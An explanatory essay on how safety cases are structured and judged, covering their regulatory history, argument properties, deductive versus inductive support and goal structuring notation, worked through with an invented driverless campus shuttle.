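# What makes a safety case well structured: properties, checks and argument methods

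## What is a safety case, and what is its argument made of?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, usually because a regulator requires one before the system can operate. The practice developed in nuclear plants, chemical works and oil platforms, then spread to railways, military equipment and medical devices. Developers of driverless vehicles now write safety cases too, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written some for AI models. The broader term "assurance case" covers the same kind of document for any critical property, such as security.

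The definition includes "acceptably" because nobody can make a system absolutely safe. The writer has to compare the remaining risk with an agreed standard, and standards vary a good deal. In US civil aviation, as Rushby explained in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), a failure that could prevent a safe landing must be so improbable that nobody expects one during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. Under the United Nations' new rules for automated driving, the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

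The definition includes the use and the environment because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong place. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, invited readers to try arguing that a house brick is safe without saying how it will be used. The writer therefore has to state which version of the system the case covers, where the system's boundaries are, how long it will run, and which dangers, such as sabotage, the case excludes. This information is context, which defines what a claim means or where it applies but does not support the claim.

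### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The top claim is the conclusion of the whole case, that this system is acceptably safe for this use in this place. The claims ultimately rest on evidence, such as test results, analyses, inspection records and experience from service. The argument connects the evidence to the claims through argument steps. Each step uses subclaims or evidence to support one claim, which can then serve as a subclaim in the step above. One test report may support claims in several parts of the argument.

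Kelly reproduces a short passage of this shape, in which the writers claim that their system meets a requirement for defence in depth. They give two subclaims: several physical barriers stand between the source of the hazard and the environment, and a protection system prevents a breach of those barriers and limits the harm if one happens anyway. They follow each subclaim with a reference to the section that gives the details. A reader can then question an identifiable step in the argument, for example by asking whether one fire could disable the barriers and the protection system together.

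Many safety cases lack this middle part, the argument. Kelly, drawing on years of reviewing safety cases and talks with other practitioners rather than on a count, describes cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) and hardly any explanation of how they relate to the safety objectives, so the reader has to guess. The other account is not fully independent, because Kelly co-wrote it with Wilson and McDermid in a 1995 paper that Rushby quotes. They always had to annotate and cross-reference the industrial safety cases they studied before they could see the argument, though they often did find a convincing one.

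Kelly argues that a safety case needs both argument and evidence, and that neither is any use alone. Without an argument, evidence is unexplained. For example, a thousand hours of faultless running on a test bench may prove a lot about an engine but nothing about the fuel line. An argument is unfounded if it has no evidence, because nobody has checked the claims it ends in. The usual chapter headings (scope, hazards, risk assessment and so on) can't replace either one. Kelly warns that an organisation can own a document called the Safety Case and still have no safety case. The Royal Air Force had a document of that name for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006.

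Standards can also leave out the argument. DO-178C, the guideline for software in airliners, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs. In effect, it specifies what evidence to produce. The committee that wrote it presumably had reasons for thinking this evidence was enough, but the guideline does not give them. Rushby tried to reconstruct the reasons for the section on reviewing a program's high-level requirements. He took its unstated claim to be that these requirements correctly represent the requirements for the whole system. Some of the objectives directly support that claim, because together they establish that nothing is missing, wrong or superfluous. Rushby had to work out the purpose of the other five. One of them, that the requirements be verifiable, seems intended to raise a reviewer's confidence in the other checks.

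DO-178C can be a good guideline even though it doesn't explain why its standard method meets the safety objectives. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty software requirements. The missing explanation matters when an engineer wants to use a method that the committee never considered. The guideline permits alternatives if the applicant explains why they meet the safety objectives, but the applicant has no printed explanation of the standard method to compare the new one with.

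### Deductive and inductive support

In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if an aircraft component is safe on the ground, in the air and in the transition between them, and the aircraft has no other mode of operation, then the component is safe in every mode. Without the premise about other modes, the step is not deductive, because the component might be dangerous in a mode that nobody listed.

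In an inductive step, the premises give good reason to believe the conclusion, but it could still be false. For example, a safety case might argue that a control program will behave correctly in service because it has passed ten thousand tests. It very likely will, but it may receive an input the testers never tried, and they cannot test every path through a program of even moderate size.

Every real safety case contains some inductive support, because its evidence is always a sample of what the system will meet. Rushby reports that the engineers who developed structured safety cases knew this and never expected to prove a system safe. But they had no agreed way to grade an argument that falls short of proof, and Rushby found that the field still had none in 2015. Rushby proposes keeping all the uncertainty in the bottom steps, which go directly from evidence to a claim, and requiring every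 step above them to be deductive. A reviewer would then know exactly what to check in each kind of step. Rushby called the proposal radical and left open whether engineers could follow it in practice.

### From fixed rules to goals

For a long time, safety law mostly specified what people had to build. The US Steamboat Act of 1852 required pressure tests and safety valves for boilers. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Britain then required at least two outlets from every seam. Rules like these helped. Rushby cites an 1899 assessment that British boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895, while working pressures rose. But a rule written after an accident protects against that kind of accident and helps little when a machine fails in a new way.

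The change of approach came in Britain, where a government committee under Lord Robens argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Precautions should also be "reasonably practicable", meaning in proportion to the risk and with some regard to cost. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. That year an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive drafted regulations that would have required hazardous sites to produce something very like a safety case. Before these became law, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. The European Community then issued a directive, based on the British work, that required such plants to produce a "safety report".

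The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later. It was still using an older permit system in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases, and within a decade of their introduction reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. This before-and-after figure cannot separate the effect of the safety cases from everything else that changed after the disaster. Kelly concludes from both Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail disaster that the people in charge had standards and were not ignorant of safety, but had never demonstrated that they had thought it through systematically.

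The use of explicit arguments in safety cases began in the nuclear industry. British engineers had been writing safety cases for reactor designs since the Windscale accident of 1957, mostly as a narrative about the design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered switching to an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, even for its emergency shutdown, but the engineers had no good way to include computers in the narrative. They therefore introduced the "structured safety case", which had to include an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals. During the 1990s the term came to mean an argument in layers of claims. One product of that work is goal structuring notation (GSN), a notation for drawing such arguments as diagrams. The UK Ministry of Defence included safety cases in its standards for ships and for safety-critical software. The US Food and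 Drug Administration came to require them from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream.

Among uses of AI, automated driving has the clearest legal requirement for a safety case. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties, but their legal force differs. Under the 1958 treaty, whose members include the EU and Japan, the rules will bind the countries that apply them, but they are still pending in December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the parties six months from 30 July to object, and objections from more than one-fifth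 of them would block the regulation. That looks unlikely, since more than half of the 62 parties voted, all in favour, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1998 treaty, which the United States, China and Canada have joined, the rules bind a country only once it writes them into its own law. The United States has not done so, and its federal road safety agency was still developing a national performance standard in July, as Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes. California finalised its own rules in April, which require manufacturers to submit detailed safety cases. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can refuse or revoke a permit, as Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues (2026) note in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*. The Teamsters union sued the department over the provisions for driverless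 heavy trucks, CBS News reported in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

### Who reads a safety case

Designers need to see which claims depend on a part while they can still change that part. Kelly therefore objects to the old habit of writing the safety case near the end of a project. For example, if a designer replaces a sensor with a cheaper one, somebody should be able to look up which subclaims rested on the old sensor's test results.

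Operators mostly need to know what the system may do, in what conditions, and what to do in an emergency. In a passage Kelly quotes from a real industrial safety case, the writers mention among cross-references that test operation "will need" operating limits to protect against hazard 17 while they gather more data on the problem. They don't say what the limits are or who sets them, so the passage is of little use to an operator.

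An independent assessor must be able to trace any claim to the original reports and see the reasoning clearly enough to challenge it. Rushby worries most about this reader. People tend to look for information that confirms what they already believe, and the best remedy seems to be several reviewers with different points of view. A whole community scrutinizes an industry guideline in this way, but a safety case for a single system may be read only by its developers and the regulator. Rushby therefore suggests building most cases from templates that many people have already examined.

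The regulator has to make a decision, often knowing less about the system than its developers do. To support that decision, the top claim should match the legal test. Otherwise, the argument may succeed and still leave the legal question open. The regulator also needs to know how much risk remains, which requirements apply, how the developer has met them, and whether anyone independent has judged the evidence sufficient.

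### An invented example: the campus shuttle

Our example is a hypothetical driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a closed campus. It travels at no more than 25 km/h, about seven metres a second. Its pedestrian detector is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The shuttle also has a separate emergency brake triggered by radar.

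## What properties should a safety argument have?

The UK Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The phrase comes from the ministry's Defence Standard 00-056 and appears again in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online guidance for buyers of military equipment. UL Standards & Engagement (2023), in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, uses "compelling, comprehensive and valid" for its standard on driverless vehicles, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) uses "clear, comprehensive and defensible".

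These are reasonable aims, but a reviewer can't check them. Whether an argument is compelling or comprehensible depends on the reader. A manager who wants the shuttle running by September, for example, may find a weak argument compelling. Engineers often use "valid" to mean "correct", but in logic only deductive steps are valid. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), uses the logical meaning. A reviewer needs narrower properties that two people reading the same page would usually agree on.

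### The top claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a claim as a statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about it, for a stated time and under stated conditions. The top claim of a safety case should also identify the system and support a particular decision. "The shuttle is safe" does none of this. The table shows how to build a better claim, using invented figures.

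| Element | Weak | Better | Trouble with the weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | "The shuttle" | "Model C with software release 3.2" | After the developer retrains the detector, the old case still seems to apply |
| Property and acceptance criterion | "is safe" | "will seriously injure fewer than one person per 10 million km" | No test result could contradict it |
| Environment | "on campus" | "on the ring road, in daylight, without snow or ice" | Somebody sends the shuttle through the delivery yard at night |
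| Period of validity | None | "from 1 March to 31 August" | Sensors age and traffic changes |
| Decision | "For information" | "To decide whether it may run without an attendant" | The case may answer a question nobody asked |

The better claim should also state how confident the developer is that the true injury rate is below the limit, because the developer can't observe that rate.

ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* asks for positive statements of objectives, not requirements or aspirations. "The shuttle shall detect pedestrians" is a requirement, and nobody can say whether it is true.

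The person who writes a safety case may not be entitled to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In British defence, a risk must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Only certain accountable people may judge whether a risk meets that test, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current issue of Part 1 of Defence Standard 00-056. A contractor would therefore do better to claim something those people can use, such as an injury rate and a list of the further precautions it considered.

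### The support for each claim

The most useful checklist for judging how well an argument's premises support its conclusion is in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body. It lists six attributes that affect whether that support is strong enough. The Club advises reviewers to name the attribute at fault, because an author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

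Coverage is how much of the conclusion the support addresses. If the developer claims that the detector finds pedestrians but tested it only on walking adults, the tests leave out children and people in wheelchairs. Better tests would include every group that uses the campus, in all the light and weather conditions that the top claim covers.

Dependency is the risk that two pieces of support share a weakness. Suppose the detector does well in two simulators that use the same model of how clothing reflects light. If the model is wrong, both results are wrong. A simulation and a track test with physical dummies are less likely to share an error.

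SCSC uses "definition" to mean how tightly the author has drawn the scope. Its example of a scope that is too narrow is a system that is safe on Tuesdays. A claim about an empty road at noon would be easy to support but useless to the university, and "in normal weather" is too vague to test. "In rain of up to 5 mm an hour" is better if the developer tested in such rain and the campus rarely gets more.

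Directness is whether the support addresses the conclusion itself. A count of the pedestrians the detector missed on the ring road is direct evidence about the detector, whereas a record that the engineers followed a good training procedure is indirect. ASEMS ranks types of argument in a similar way, with proofs and repeatable measurements first, then statistical estimates, then independent reviews, and last indirect arguments from the process or the competence of staff. ASEMS calls this a general order, and it has exceptions. For example, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

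Direct evidence can still lack relevance, for example because it concerns an earlier version of the software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest testing for this by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe divides the difference between these two probabilities by their sum. Suppose release 3.1 of the shuttle's software passed its tests, and the developer then retrained the detector so heavily that the old results are no evidence about release 3.2. The old pass is equally likely whether or not the new detector works, say 0.9 in both cases, so the measure is (0.9 − 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0. A new test that a good detector would pass with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1 scores 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such numbers in most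 cases, and they think an informal judgement of "low", "medium" or "high" brings much of the benefit.

Robustness is how far the evidence can change before the conclusion fails. If the shuttle must stop within 12 metres and takes 11.9, a worn tyre could make the claim false, while a result of 9 metres leaves some margin. But SCSC add that a narrow pass under pessimistic assumptions may be more persuasive than a wide pass under optimistic ones. Stopping in 11.9 metres on wet leaves with worn tyres is probably better evidence than stopping in 9 metres on dry asphalt with new ones.

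### The argument as a whole

An argument can fail as a whole even if each step is good. It should be connected, so that every claim and item of evidence leads to the top claim and no claim supports itself. It is easy to write a circular argument by accident. For example, the shuttle's developer might argue that the detector is accurate because it agrees with the labels on the test images, when the developerıchecked those labels by running the detector. Using labels from people who never saw the detector's output would avoid this circularity. If an appendix contains a battery fire report that no claim refers to, the report is disconnected and should either support a claim or be removed.

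Each claim should also be traceable to its evidence. "Testing confirmed the detector's performance" gives a reviewer nothing to look up. The structure standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), divides an item of evidence into four parts: the record, the scope in which it applies, its uncertainty, and the assumptions behind it. For the shuttle, this might be a numbered test report for release 3.2, covering daylight only, with distances accurate to 20 centimetres, on the assumption that the surveyors marked the dummies' positions correctly. SCSC also expect the reviewer to open the record. If a developer claims to have closed every hazard in the hazard log, the reviewer should check that the log lists them all as closed.

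Assumptions should be explicit. SCSC define an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath it. The shuttle's case might depend on the university keeping lorries off the ring road. If nobody has written that down, the estates office could let lorries in without knowing it had undermined the safety case. A better case states the assumption and names the person who must report any change. Many claims rest on assumptions early in a project, and under ASEMS, developers should replace these assumptions with evidence as testing proceeds.

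The author must also address evidence against the claims. If a student complains that the shuttle braked late for her, the case should include the complaint and what the developer found when it investigated. SCSC rate addressing such evidence among the hardest parts of the work, because there is no clear point at which to stop and a reviewer needs to know the field well to notice what is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby also require that no credible doubt remain that would change the conclusion.

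Rigour should be in proportion to the possible harm. A shuttle's safety case, for example, should examine the pedestrian detector in more depth than the risk of trapped fingers. The Ministry of Defence draws on guidance from the Health and Safety Executive that matches the demonstration to the risk. Where risks are broadly acceptable, following up-to-date codes and good practice can be enough. For higher risks that are still tolerable, the developer must also show that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The developer must reduce intolerable risks whatever the cost. ISO/IEC/IEEE add that the confidence a case can achieve depends on the complexity of the system, the developer's experience with the technology and the novelty of the argument. A neural network from a young company would need more support than a conventional brake from an established supplier.

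Finally, the argument should be easy to change. ISO/IEC/IEEE point out that a change in the system, its surroundings or its use can affect the context and assumptions of the case. If the shuttle's writers repeat the detector's miss rate in nine chapters, they will probably overlook one when they update it. Stating the rate once and linking the other claims to it lets them see what to re-examine after each retraining.

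### Must each step be conclusive?

Engineers disagree about how strong the link between subclaims and a claim has to be. SCSC describe safety arguments as "generally inductive", so the reviewer has to judge whether the support is sufficient. They note that a critic can in theory always add a fact that breaks an inductive step. For example, someone might conclude that a driver travelling at 80 miles an hour is breaking the speed limit, but the conclusion fails if the road is private. SCSC advise reviewers to use judgement in raising such objections, because otherwise they will be seeking an unattainable deductive argument.

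Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive. Their method, Assurance 2.0, develops Rushby's 2015 proposal to confine uncertainty to the steps that introduce evidence. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they argue that if the subclaims merely suggest the parent claim, the step is either a fallacy or lacks a subclaim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. The safety case's author closes the gap with a side claim, a condition that must hold for the step to be justified. In the speeding example, the side claim would be that the vehicle is on a public road with a limit below 80. The doubt remains, but someone can now check it as an explicit claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the top claim is only plausible, because the premises are only plausible.

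The two positions are closer than they appear. In the part of its standard that defines the notation, SCSC specifies that an author who draws two subclaims under a claim asserts that the claim is true if both subclaims are, which is close to a deductive reading. SCSC uses the word "inductive" in its guidance for reviewers, who must decide whether to believe that assertion.

The difference matters in one step of the shuttle's case. The top claim is that the shuttle will seriously injure fewer than one person per 10 million kilometres. The author supports it with three subclaims, each putting the serious injury rate below one per 10 million kilometres for one group: people crossing the road ahead, people stepping out from behind parked cars, and people waiting at stops.

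A reviewer using SCSC's attributes would ask about coverage and might notice that the list omits passengers, who could fall when the emergency brake triggers. An author following Assurance 2.0 would have to write a side claim that the shuttle can seriously injure people only in these three ways. Writing that claim down would show that it is false, and the author would add passengers as a fourth group. The author would also have to explain why an acceptable rate for each group makes the total acceptable. It doesn't, because four rates just below the limit add up to almost four times the limit. Each group therefore needs a limit of a quarter of an injury per 10 million kilometres.

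With those repairs, the step is deductive. But the side claim that the four groups cover everyone still needs support, perhaps from a hazard analysis and accident records for the campus minibuses. Neither can rule out a fifth group, so the reviewer still has to ask how much the evidence covers.

The deductive rule worked better on this step because it exposed the error in the addition. None of SCSC's six attributes specifically covers that error, although a careful reviewer might still find it. But the rule only helps if the side claims are specific. An author can make any step deductive by adding "these subclaims are sufficient", which gives the reviewer no new information. Bloomfield and Rushby openly use this in early drafts, where an unsupported side claim that something is missing serves as a reminder to return to the step.

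Sound safety arguments are harder to make for neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and they leave machine learning to other papers. Nobody understands the shuttle's neural-network detector that well. Its safety case will depend heavily on a side claim that the test images resemble those the cameras will capture in service, and the evidence for that can only be inductive. Writing the side claim down is still worthwhile, because the university can then see what it would be relying on.

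### What the current standards require

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 and 15026-2 are on the deductive side, because both define an assurance case as containing a "convincing and sound argument", and a sound argument is a valid one with only true premises. Taken literally, this means a safety case with one false premise would not be an assurance case, and its authors might never know. Yet 15026-2 also lists the inference from subclaims to claim as a source of uncertainty, which makes sense only if authors can be wrong about whether a step is valid.

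The standard does not enforce the definition either, because, according to its introduction, it places no requirements on the quality of the contents. It requires a structure consisting of a supported claim, a set of evidence items and a narrative report, along with a way to ensure that each term has one clear meaning. Under the standard, a case that still contains a placeholder argument is incomplete. The author chooses the notation and the top claim. A shuttle case with a precise top claim and a weak test programme could therefore conform.

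UL 4600 focuses more on what the argument covers. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case built on claims and supplied long lists of prompts for driverless road vehicles. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) and the announcement by UL Standards & Engagement say that the current third edition covers building and evaluating safety arguments for vehicles that operate without human supervision, and adds lorries. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, defended the first edition's length in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. He explained that developers have to do only what matters for their vehicle, and that the lists are there so they don't miss something that does. A prompt about passengers falling during an emergency stop would have revealed the omission in the shuttle's argument,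 but not the faulty addition.

### Properties that conflict

Completeness conflicts with brevity. ASEMS warns that reviewers find it harder to spot an omission than to check what is in front of them, which favours long prompt lists and full records. But readers can also miss things in long documents. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the Nimrod crash, wanted safety cases to be succinct and easy to understand. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that excessive caution leads people to include unnecessary evidence "just in case" and can even lead to the rejection of good systems. One remedy is to keep the full case and write a short report to accompany it. ISO/IEC/IEEE provide for such a report, which contains the claim and a complete index to the argument and evidence. The shuttle's developer could then give the university a ten-page report and give the assessor the full case as well.

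Brevity can also conflict with independence. If one track test supports five claims, the case is shorter, but a fault in the test's measuring equipment weakens all five. A candid account of the evidence against a claim gives careful readers more reason to trust the case, but makes it less persuasive to hurried readers.

Each condition the developer adds to the top claim makes the claim easier to support but the shuttle less useful. If the case covers only daylight, the university must find another way to get people home on winter evenings, and the alternative may be more dangerous than the shuttle. The developer and the university should therefore agree on the conditions before anyone collects evidence.

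## How does goal structuring notation set out an argument?

Goal structuring notation (GSN) sets out an argument as a diagram. Each claim, item of evidence and assumption has its own box, whose shape shows which kind of statement it contains. Arrows run from each claim to its support, so a reader can follow them from the top claim down to the evidence.

### Where the notation came from

Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the early 1990s. They began with the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 divided everyday arguments into six parts: a claim, the data behind it, a "warrant" explaining why the data support the claim, backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably", and possible rebuttals. But industrial users wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*.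 The researchers therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with a method from requirements engineering for breaking a system's goals down into smaller ones.

Companies such as Rolls-Royce tried the notation with promising results but used it inconsistently. In his 1998 thesis, Tim Kelly, a research student at York, then defined the symbols more clearly and set out a six-step method for building a diagram. A few years later, Kelly listed the Eurofighter's avionics, the extension of London Underground's Jubilee line and Swedish air traffic control among the notation's uses.

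The university also cites a report that 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN. The report came from Adelard, a company that sells GSN software, and the university was documenting the impact of its own research, so both had an interest in showing that the notation was popular. But *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), a paper by researchers elsewhere, uses a different standard for its arguments and still draws them in GSN because practitioners generally know it better.

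Users from industry and universities published a community standard for the notation in November 2011 and revised it in January 2018. The current edition, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), added symbols for challenging an argument and for giving reasons to be confident in it. It also covers reusable patterns and arguments split into modules. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* lists version 3 as the latest. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable description of the notation, was revised in January 2026 and still uses version 3 as its source.

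### The shapes and arrows

The examples in this table concern a factory press.

| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "The press halts if anyone opens the safety cage" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how lower goals support a higher one | "Argument over each operating hazard" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Inspection report, section 4" |
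| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition, or a reference to information that fixes meaning or scope | "List of operating hazards" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "Only trained staff use the press" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a goal, its wording or a strategy | "The industry standard recommends this approach" |
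| Undeveloped marker | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | No text; it marks a line of argument that the author has not developed | |

Every element except the marker also has a unique identifier, such as G1 for a goal or Sn1 for a solution. Identifiers were optional before version 3, as SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) notes.

The "supported by" arrow has a solid head and runs from a claim to its support. A goal may point to other goals, to a strategy or to a solution, but a strategy may point only to goals. An author therefore can't put a test report directly under a strategy and has to write a claim that the report supports.

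The "in context of" arrow, which has a hollow head, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. A context or assumption applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to, so the author need not repeat it. For example, if the context of the top goal defines a serious injury as one that needs a night in hospital, a goal further down can't count only deaths. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

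The arrows must never form a loop, but one element may support several others.

When several "supported by" arrows leave one goal, SCSC treats them as a single argument step, so if an author draws two strategies under a goal, the argument needs both.

### Building the shuttle's argument from the top

Kelly's six-step method starts with the top goal. SCSC warns authors against "jumping ahead" by stating a means instead of the objective. "The shuttle has a radar emergency brake" would be a poor top goal because the university wants to know whether the shuttle will hurt people. A better one, G1, shortens the earlier top claim to "The shuttle will seriously injure fewer than one person per 10 million kilometres in service conditions".

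In step 2, the author defines any terms in the goal that a reader could misunderstand. For G1, context element C1 refers to a document of definitions, D1. D1 defines "service conditions" as the ring road in daylight, without snow or ice, from 1 March to 31 August, and a "serious injury" as one that needs a night in hospital.

Experts differ on whether to define "safe" at this point. SCSC's main example claims that a press is "acceptably safe to operate" in a particular plant. The context defines the press, its operation and the plant, but the argument beneath defines "acceptably safe". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, by Richard Hawkins of York, uses an insulin pump as its example and defines "adequately safe" immediately in the context, to mean that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Hawkins's approach seems better, because an author who leaves the term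 open can adjust its meaning to suit the evidence. G1 avoids this problem by giving a number.

In step 3 the author chooses a strategy by asking what would convince a reader that the goal is true. One common strategy is to divide a claim into smaller ones, and another is to restate it in terms closer to the evidence. For example, an author might support "the plant meets the requirement for defence in depth" with "three independent systems can shut the plant down". Strategy S1 divides the people the shuttle could injure into the four groups identified earlier.

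In step 4 the author explains the basis of the strategy. S1 introduces groups, so D1 must also list them. S1 needs a justification, J1, which explains why it is enough to keep each group's injury rate below a quarter of the overall limit.

In step 5, the author writes the subgoals that the strategy calls for. There is one for each of the four groups, and another, G2, which claims that the groups include everyone. The author then returns to step 1 with each new goal. G3, about people crossing ahead, depends on how often the shuttle has to brake for them. D1 therefore defines a "crossing" as an occasion when the shuttle would hit someone crossing ahead if it did not brake. The author assumes a limit on how often this happens (A1) and makes one claim about each of the shuttle's two braking systems (G4 and G5). The author leaves out the strategy here, which SCSC permits.

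Once a claim is simple enough for evidence to support it directly, the author adds a solution (step 6), preferably one that refers to the relevant section of a report rather than the whole document.

Authors can also write GSN arguments as text. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) presents part of a safety case both as a GSN diagram and as structured prose. In the version below, an indented goal, strategy or solution supports the element above it, and lines in parentheses give context, assumptions and justifications.

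```
G1  Shuttle Model C with software release 3.2 will seriously injure
    fewer than one person per 10 million km in service conditions
    (C1  Definitions: document D1)

    S1  Argument over each group of people the shuttle could injure
        (J1  Four rates below 0.25 add up to less than 1)

        G2  The four groups include everyone the shuttle could
            seriously injure                          [undeveloped]

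        G3  The shuttle will seriously injure fewer than 0.25 people
            crossing ahead per 10 million km
            (A1  There is less than one crossing every 4 km)

            G4  Detector-triggered braking fails in fewer than
                1 in 10,000 crossings
                Sn1  Road test report T1, section 3

            G5  Radar-triggered braking fails in fewer than
                1 in 1,000 crossings
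                Sn2  Track test report T2, section 5

        G6  The shuttle will seriously injure fewer than 0.25 people
            stepping out from behind parked cars per 10 million km

[undeveloped]

        G7  The shuttle will seriously injure fewer than 0.25 people
            waiting at stops per 10 million km        [undeveloped]

        G8  The shuttle will seriously injure fewer than 0.25
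            passengers per 10 million km              [undeveloped]
```

The calculation under G3 starts with fewer than 2.5 million crossings in 10 million kilometres. Detector-triggered braking fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these, or fewer than 250. The author then assumes that radar-triggered braking fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases, which leaves fewer than 0.25 collisions. To be cautious, the author counts every collision as a serious injury.

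Authors often find partway down the argument that they lack evidence for a claim. If they can't find more, SCSC tells them to weaken the claim to fit the available evidence, then work back up and check every claim that depends on it. Suppose the road tests in T1 included only adults. G4 would then have to be limited to adults, and so would G3 and eventually G1. A university with a nursery on campus could not accept that, so the developer would have to run more tests.

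It is much cheaper to discover such a gap before the test programme ends. ASEMS therefore recommends drawing the diagram early in a project and using it to decide which evidence to collect. Hawkins also recommends looking for reasons why each layer might be wrong before starting the next.

### Building upward from the evidence

SCSC adapts Kelly's method for situations where the evidence already exists, so that the author starts with the evidence and works upward in seven steps. For example, a company may have tested a system for years before anyone asks for a safety case, or it may need to repair an old case whose argument is unclear.

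The shuttle's developer could use this method for G2, the claim that the four groups include everyone. Suppose the university has ten years of accident records for its campus minibuses, kept for its insurers, and the developer has a report from a hazard workshop. The records and the report are the evidence identified in step 1.

In step 2, the author writes a modest claim about what each item establishes. The records might support "Every serious injury in the minibus records was to someone in one of the four groups". This claim is about the records, not yet about the shuttle. The workshop report might support "The workshop found no way for the shuttle to seriously injure anyone outside the four groups".

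The author then looks for a higher goal that the two claims could support together, describes the strategy that connects them, and adds any context, which here would include the years and routes that the records cover. SCSC warns that authors may jump too quickly to the goal they want, and may need several attempts to find a useful combination.

In step 6 the author checks the structure from the top down, asking whether the lower claims are enough. A minibus has a driver who might notice a child leaning against the back, so the records could miss dangers that arise only when there is no driver. The author has to check whether the workshop considered those dangers. In step 7 the author joins the finished fragment to the main argument, under G2.

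Working upward is better when the evidence already exists and the author can't easily get more. It also helps with old safety cases written as ordinary text. The author can highlight the claims, evidence and assumptions in different colours, work out how they connect, and then draw the diagram. For a new system it is usually better to start at the top, because the developer can then use the argument to decide which tests to run. An argument built only from existing evidence can easily omit a danger that nobody measured.

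SCSC recommends the upward method only to people experienced in GSN, because it takes skill to see which claims a set of evidence can support. The author may also be tempted to stretch the evidence to reach a goal someone else has already chosen. For example, if the records covered only weekdays, the claim would have to be limited to weekdays.

### Wording the boxes

SCSC requires each goal to be a sentence with a subject and a verb, because a goal is a claim. "Radar-triggered braking fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings" is a goal, but "Brake performance" isn't, because it has no verb. Each goal should contain only one claim. An author should split the claim that a design copes with both common-cause and common-mode faults into two goals, because the evidence may support one and not the other. SCSC calls the worst violation of this rule the "essay in the box", in which an author summarises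 the whole argument in one element. The summary usually contains several claims, which the author can't support separately.

A strategy describes the reasoning, not the system. SCSC would replace "Interlocks used" with "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks". A useful test is to delete every strategy and check whether the remaining claims still make the same argument. If they don't, a strategy contains a claim, which nothing can properly support there. S1 would fail this test if it read "Argument over the four groups, which include everyone". In the shuttle argument, that claim is in G2 instead.

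A solution should only name the evidence, as in "Track test report T2, section 5". The statement "Track tests show that the brake works" makes a claim, so it belongs in a goal.

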